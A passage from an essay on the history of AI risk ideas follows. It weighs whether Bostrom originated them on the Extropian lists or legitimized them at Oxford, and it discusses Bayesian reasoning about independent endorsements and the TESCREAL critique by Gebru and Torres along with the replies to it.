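Originating and legitimizing an idea are separate acts even when one person does both, and it would be a mistake to give Bostrom's 1998 posts the authority of his 2012 paper. A critic could therefore accept everything above and still say that he originated ideas as an Extropian and legitimized them as an academic, but that critic would no longer be asking anyone to choose between the two answers. Bostrom's two careers also overlapped. In 1997 he gave the same argument about self-rewarding machines to the Extropians and, within months, to academic readers. In 2005 he published his history of transhumanism in a transhumanist journal under his Oxford affiliation, and Pearson Longman reprinted it in 2011 in a collection called *Academic Writing Across the Disciplines*.

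The objection that a doctoral student is not yet part of academic philosophy is harder to answer. When Bostrom argued with Yudkowsky in December 1998, he had no doctorate, and *Mind* had not yet published his article on the Doomsday argument. No referee or supervisor had approved what he told the list about machine motives. On this view, a student discussed some interesting ideas among transhumanists, and Oxford legitimized them later.

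This objection is partly right, because an idea can come from an academic philosopher without coming from academic philosophy. Bostrom was studying philosophy full-time and teaching logic, and he used a philosopher's distinction between judging and being moved to act. He was at least a philosopher in training, but the discipline had shown no interest in his posts, so it is an overstatement to credit academic philosophy with these particular ideas.

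The objection is much weaker for existential risk. Bostrom already had his doctorate and a lectureship at Yale when he presented that idea in the spring of 2001, yet he took it to nanotechnology enthusiasts and Extropians first. He also did more at Oxford than legitimize the ideas, since he greatly strengthened his argument about machine motives there.

A third worry is that one man's career cannot settle the history of a field. Bostrom's career is enough to refute the claim that the two answers *always* exclude each other, since that takes only one counterexample, but it is far from enough to show that AI risk ideas *usually* came from people who belonged to both communities. The other people in this history followed different paths. Good had no movement to join, Yudkowsky had no academic training, and Chalmers became well known as a philosopher before he wrote about the singularity. A historian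 would need to trace each idea separately, and might find few others with a path like Bostrom's.

Finally, the ideas Bostrom originated may be less important than the ones he legitimized. Good proposed the intelligence explosion, Omohundro explained why machines would seek resources, and Yudkowsky did more than anyone to show how hard it is to specify human values. Bostrom's concept of a singleton is interesting, but people can worry about dangerous machines without it. If the most important ideas came from others, his role was mostly to legitimize them, and it matters little that he also originated some of his own.

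One way to judge an idea's importance is to consider what would be lost without it. Without the category of existential risk, a machine that killed everyone would still be a disaster, though it would be harder to compare with other disasters. But the whole case for AI risk depends on the claim that a machine can be intelligent without having good motives. If that claim were false, a clever enough machine would behave well without anyone's help. Yudkowsky believed something close to this until about 2002, and he wanted to build such a machine as soon as possible.

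So at least one of the ideas that Bostrom openly defended early on is essential, but he may not have been the first to have it. Good took it for granted in 1959 when he advised giving machines the right aim, since that advice would have been pointless if intelligence supplied the aim by itself. The objection therefore reduces Bostrom's credit, but it does not restore the dichotomy, because much of the credit he loses goes to people who were neither academic philosophers nor transhumanists.

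### What if there had been no lists?

Bostrom would probably have written about dangerous machines even without the Extropians, though we can't know for certain. Turing, Good, the novelist Thomas J. Ryan and Vinge had all reached versions of the basic worry without the Extropians' help before the start of the public archive. Bostrom had studied artificial intelligence as an undergraduate, the books by Moravec and Drexler were in print, and he may have drafted his first paper on superintelligence before he posted its main argument.

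But he would have had fewer good opponents. Hanson corrected his account of stable goals, Brown made him explain how a machine could misread its values, and Yudkowsky pressed him to say what a fundamental value was. Academic readers probably would not have done the same, since the commentators in *Futures* had mostly not challenged his views about motives. The lists probably sharpened the arguments about goals and led to them being made some years earlier.

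The Extropians also kept discussing the subject. Good proposed an association to study superhuman machines in 1970, and nothing came of it for thirty years. Keeping enough people interested in the idea seems to have been harder than having it. By the time Bostrom had money for an institute, a few dozen people had already spent years arguing about these questions without pay, and he could hire or consult some of them. Without the mailing lists, Yudkowsky would have lost even more than Bostrom, because they were the nearest thing he had to a university seminar.

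### What if there had been no Oxford?

This question has an easy version and a hard one. In the easy version, a university other than Oxford employs Bostrom. This is quite plausible, since he had already taught at Yale, and he could have written much the same papers elsewhere. But he might not have had an institute. Ough describes Martin's support as "a stroke of luck" that Bostrom's membership of the Oxford faculty made possible, and few donors in 2005 wanted to pay for research on humanity's distant future.

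In the hard version, no university supports work on these ideas. Technologists would probably still have heard about AI risk. Yudkowsky's institute opened five years before FHI, and Goertzel wrote in 2015 that Yudkowsky's ideas had moved towards the mainstream through contact with FHI "along with many other means". Yudkowsky had blog posts, a popular series of Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking, and an organisation that ran "rationality boot camps", none of which depended on a philosophy faculty. Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, notes that Sam Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize, and that Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, a critical book on Silicon Valley's visions of the future, begins with Yudkowsky's ideas.

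Altman also admired *Superintelligence*, so his opinion does not prove that Oxford was unnecessary, even for technologists. The book also helped attract money. According to Ough, Musk's donation was the first major funding for technical work on AI safety and came after Musk publicly praised the book.

FHI probably mattered more for reaching philosophers and officials. It is hard to imagine a United Nations committee inviting a self-taught blogger in 2015, or a moral philosopher like Parfit reading that blogger's mailing-list posts. Chalmers's article suggests that some philosophers would have taken up the subject without FHI, but FHI also trained young researchers. It presented AI alongside more widely accepted dangers too. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which had chapters on asteroid impacts, nuclear war and totalitarianism, and this made it easier for cautious readers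 to take the more speculative threats seriously.

If these guesses are right, the lists mattered mainly for developing the arguments and Oxford mainly for finding them an audience. Even without either, the breakthroughs in deep learning after 2012 would have made people worry about AI, though perhaps with cruder ideas about what could go wrong.

### Was Oxford's support independent confirmation?

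Knowing where an idea originated also helps people who cannot judge the argument themselves and have to rely partly on who else believes it. They might be unimpressed by a claim on a mailing list, then become more confident in it when they notice that researchers at Oxford agree. How much more confident they should be depends on whether the Oxford researchers reached their view independently.

Suppose a reader gives some claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then an expert endorses it. Suppose the expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem tells the reader to multiply by it:

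new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

One endorsement turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. If a second, equally reliable expert has examined the claim independently, the reader multiplies by 3 again and gets 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. But if the second expert simply repeats the first, the repetition is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 9.

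| What the reader has heard | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| A report and its echo | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 9 | 50% |

A reader who mistakes a repeated report for an independent one will be twice as confident as they should be. Most real cases fall between repetition and independence. If the second expert learned the subject from the first but did some checking, the second likelihood ratio might be 1.5, and the reader's confidence should be about 33 per cent.

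FHI's support for AI risk ideas was one of these intermediate cases. Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler had belonged to the same circle as Yudkowsky, so FHI and Yudkowsky's institute were not fully independent sources. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky had disagreed about machine motives in 1998, and Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind for his own reasons, which makes their later agreement better evidence than if they had agreed all along. Some of FHI's other researchers, such as Toby Ord, had no history on the mailing lists. Stuart Russell, who reached similar conclusions after a career in AI research, was even more independent.

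Surveys of experts need the same care. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran more than ten years earlier. According to its acknowledgements, Ord and Sandberg helped with the questionnaire and Stuart Armstrong made most of the graphs. All three worked at FHI. The questionnaire also went to a group called the "TOP100", who did not need to share FHI's opinions to answer it. Their answers are therefore fairly good independent evidence, but the choice and wording of the questions are not.

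Goertzel mentions that Bostrom's book also cites a survey that Goertzel and his father carried out with Seth Baum at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most of the experts in the surveys Bostrom cited expected human-level AI this century. But people who attend an AGI conference are more likely than most to think AGI is possible.

None of this affects a reader who can follow the arguments. The claim that a machine with almost any goal has a use for more resources is equally strong whether it was made at Oxford or on a mailing list. The arithmetic applies only to the part of someone's confidence that comes from trusting other people.

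### Do these movements form a single ideology?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Émile P. Torres, who found Bostrom's 1996 email, draw a stronger conclusion from the overlapping memberships. They argue that the Extropians, Bostrom and today's AI companies belong to one "bundle" of ideologies, which they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope of colonising space and re-engineering the universe, and rationalism refers to the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning.

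Bostrom was one of the reasons for the acronym. In a public conversation that the news site Truthdig transcribed as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalled drafting a paper with a co-author and having to keep stopping to list people's affiliations, so it was quicker to invent a word. Torres gave Bostrom as the example. He was a transhumanist, had joined the Extropians, expected the singularity, and knew Goertzel, whom Torres considers the leading modern cosmist. He also had close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists and helped to found longtermism. FHI shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

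Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle, and calls the bundle "kind of a cohesive entity" that has lasted from the late 1980s to the present. They trace it back to twentieth-century eugenics. In Torres's account, early eugenicists tried to change the population by controlling who had children, and some of them developed transhumanism by asking why they should stop at perfecting humans. Second-wave eugenicists, from the 1970s onwards, hoped to change individuals instead, using genetic engineering and other new technologies.

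Torres extends the critique to both AI "doomers" and the accelerationists who want to build AGI quickly, arguing that they hope for the same future of digital minds, space colonies and immortality, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Torres still held this view in the spring of 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. The Religion News Service newsletter item *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reported that Torres regards the division between the two groups as ultimately a family quarrel.

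Gebru was more concerned with power. She told Truthdig's audience that ten years earlier, AI researchers could laugh at people who talked like this, or avoid them. By the time of the conversation, those people were funding and founding the largest companies in her field, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

Maréchal's related complaint, in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), is that many people now accept the movement's conclusions, such as the belief that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, as settled fact while ignoring the odder beliefs behind them. That is a fair criticism of anyone who accepted the conclusions on trust. But whether AI will transform work or politics depends on facts about machines and economies, and there is far more evidence on the question now than when the Extropians were speculating about it.

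Gebru and Torres are mostly right about the social facts. Bostrom and several of his colleagues belonged to nearly all of these groups, whose memberships clearly overlapped. But people on the same mailing list can hold different ideologies. In 1998 the two most important figures in this history disagreed about whether to give a superintelligence human-friendly values. The WTA existed partly because its founders did not want Extropian politics. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, an essay by Apolline Taillandier, distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of a posthuman future, and treats the prevention of existential risk as one of several changing narratives. Bell and Taillandier likewise describe various ideological forms of transhumanism over more than a century.

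Some of the firmest opposition has come from transhumanism's own left wing. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt, have called the TESCREAL idea a conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. They discussed their objections again in July 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*. Hughes, a former executive director of the WTA, is defending his own movement, but he has also spent more than twenty years arguing with libertarian transhumanists about inequality and the role of the state. That long dispute is evidence against the critics' claim of a cohesive ideology.

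Ozy Brennan takes a more moderate position in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepting that Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, share assumptions that outsiders may not notice. Both think that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats, who would look rather similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. The acronym can therefore be useful, but it is a poor guide to what any particular person believes. Brennan points out that effective altruists often accept the arguments about AI without accepting transhumanism.

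Brennan overstates how rarely Torres makes this distinction, at least if the Truthdig conversation is typical. Torres said there that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. The problem is that Torres still speaks of one cohesive entity after granting these differences.

### Can an argument's origin count against it?

Even if the movements did form a single ideology with roots in eugenics, it would not follow that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim because of its origin, without examining the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. The claim that a very intelligent machine might pursue a harmful goal includes no premise about improving the human species. It holds, no matter who makes it, if a machine can be very intelligent without having good motives and if people might choose its goals badly.

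People with opposed values sometimes reach the same conclusion about AI, which suggests that the conclusion does not depend on one ideology. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky, who agrees with Torres on little else, wants an indefinite pause.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Someone who believes AI might cause human extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who does not will worry more about climate change. This is nearly right, but it holds less well when the probability of extinction is very low. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is terrible even if future generations count for nothing. At one chance in a billion, the expected toll is eight, and only somebody who gives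 enormous weight to people who do not yet exist would make that a global priority. The lower the probability, the more the case for prioritizing AI risk depends on longtermist values, and the more relevant it is to ask where those values came from.

Knowing where an idea came from can therefore help readers find a hidden premise. Torres pointed out in Truthdig that Bostrom first defined existential risk in terms of transhumanism and soon added explicitly utilitarian considerations. The observation is useful because Bostrom's original list of disasters includes a future in which people survive but never become posthuman. Readers who know that a transhumanist wrote the list are more likely to notice that this item needs a separate defence, though they still have to decide whether that defence succeeds.

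*Remarks about longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar distinction in defense of longtermism. It concedes that some early longtermists put too much emphasis on technological utopias, but argues that Torres confuses this one strand with longtermism as a whole. Arguments against those utopias therefore don't refute the view that distant generations matter.

Some critics also get the order of events wrong. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues in a working paper that inverting transhumanism's optimism was a key part of the strategy behind longtermism. In this account, the movement's advocates talked about safety and existential risk while still promoting the same technologies. This is an especially strong version of the "legitimized" answer, because it holds that talking about danger was a way to gain influence over policy and research.

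Legitimization does not explain Bostrom's early posts, though it may describe how some organisations later presented themselves. He warned about malicious machines in 1996 and badly chosen values in 1998, writing to a mailing list of enthusiasts who needed no reassurance about technology and had no research budgets to give him. The WTA's announcement shows that he wanted academic respectability early on, but he did not use AI risk to get it.

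The same method can work against the people who use it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' talk of secular millenarianism to early and mid-twentieth-century religious and political arguments about determinism and a coming Christian golden age. If suspect origins were enough to refute an idea, they would refute the critique as well, but they refute neither the critique nor the ideas it targets.

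The rule about independent reports also applies to the critics. A reader may find their view on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, then in a talk by Torres, and then in a news story quoting Torres. These count as one independent report because the talk and the news story repeat the same view.

Gebru and Torres also have an argument that does not depend on where the ideas came from. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they say that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose because they know what it is supposed to do, but that "AGI" is too poorly defined to be tested for safety in the same way. They conclude that companies should not assume they ought to build it. A transhumanist who dismissed this argument because Torres is a disillusioned longtermist would also be committing the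 genetic fallacy. Yudkowsky should find it easy to agree with the argument, since he thinks nobody yet knows how to build AGI safely.
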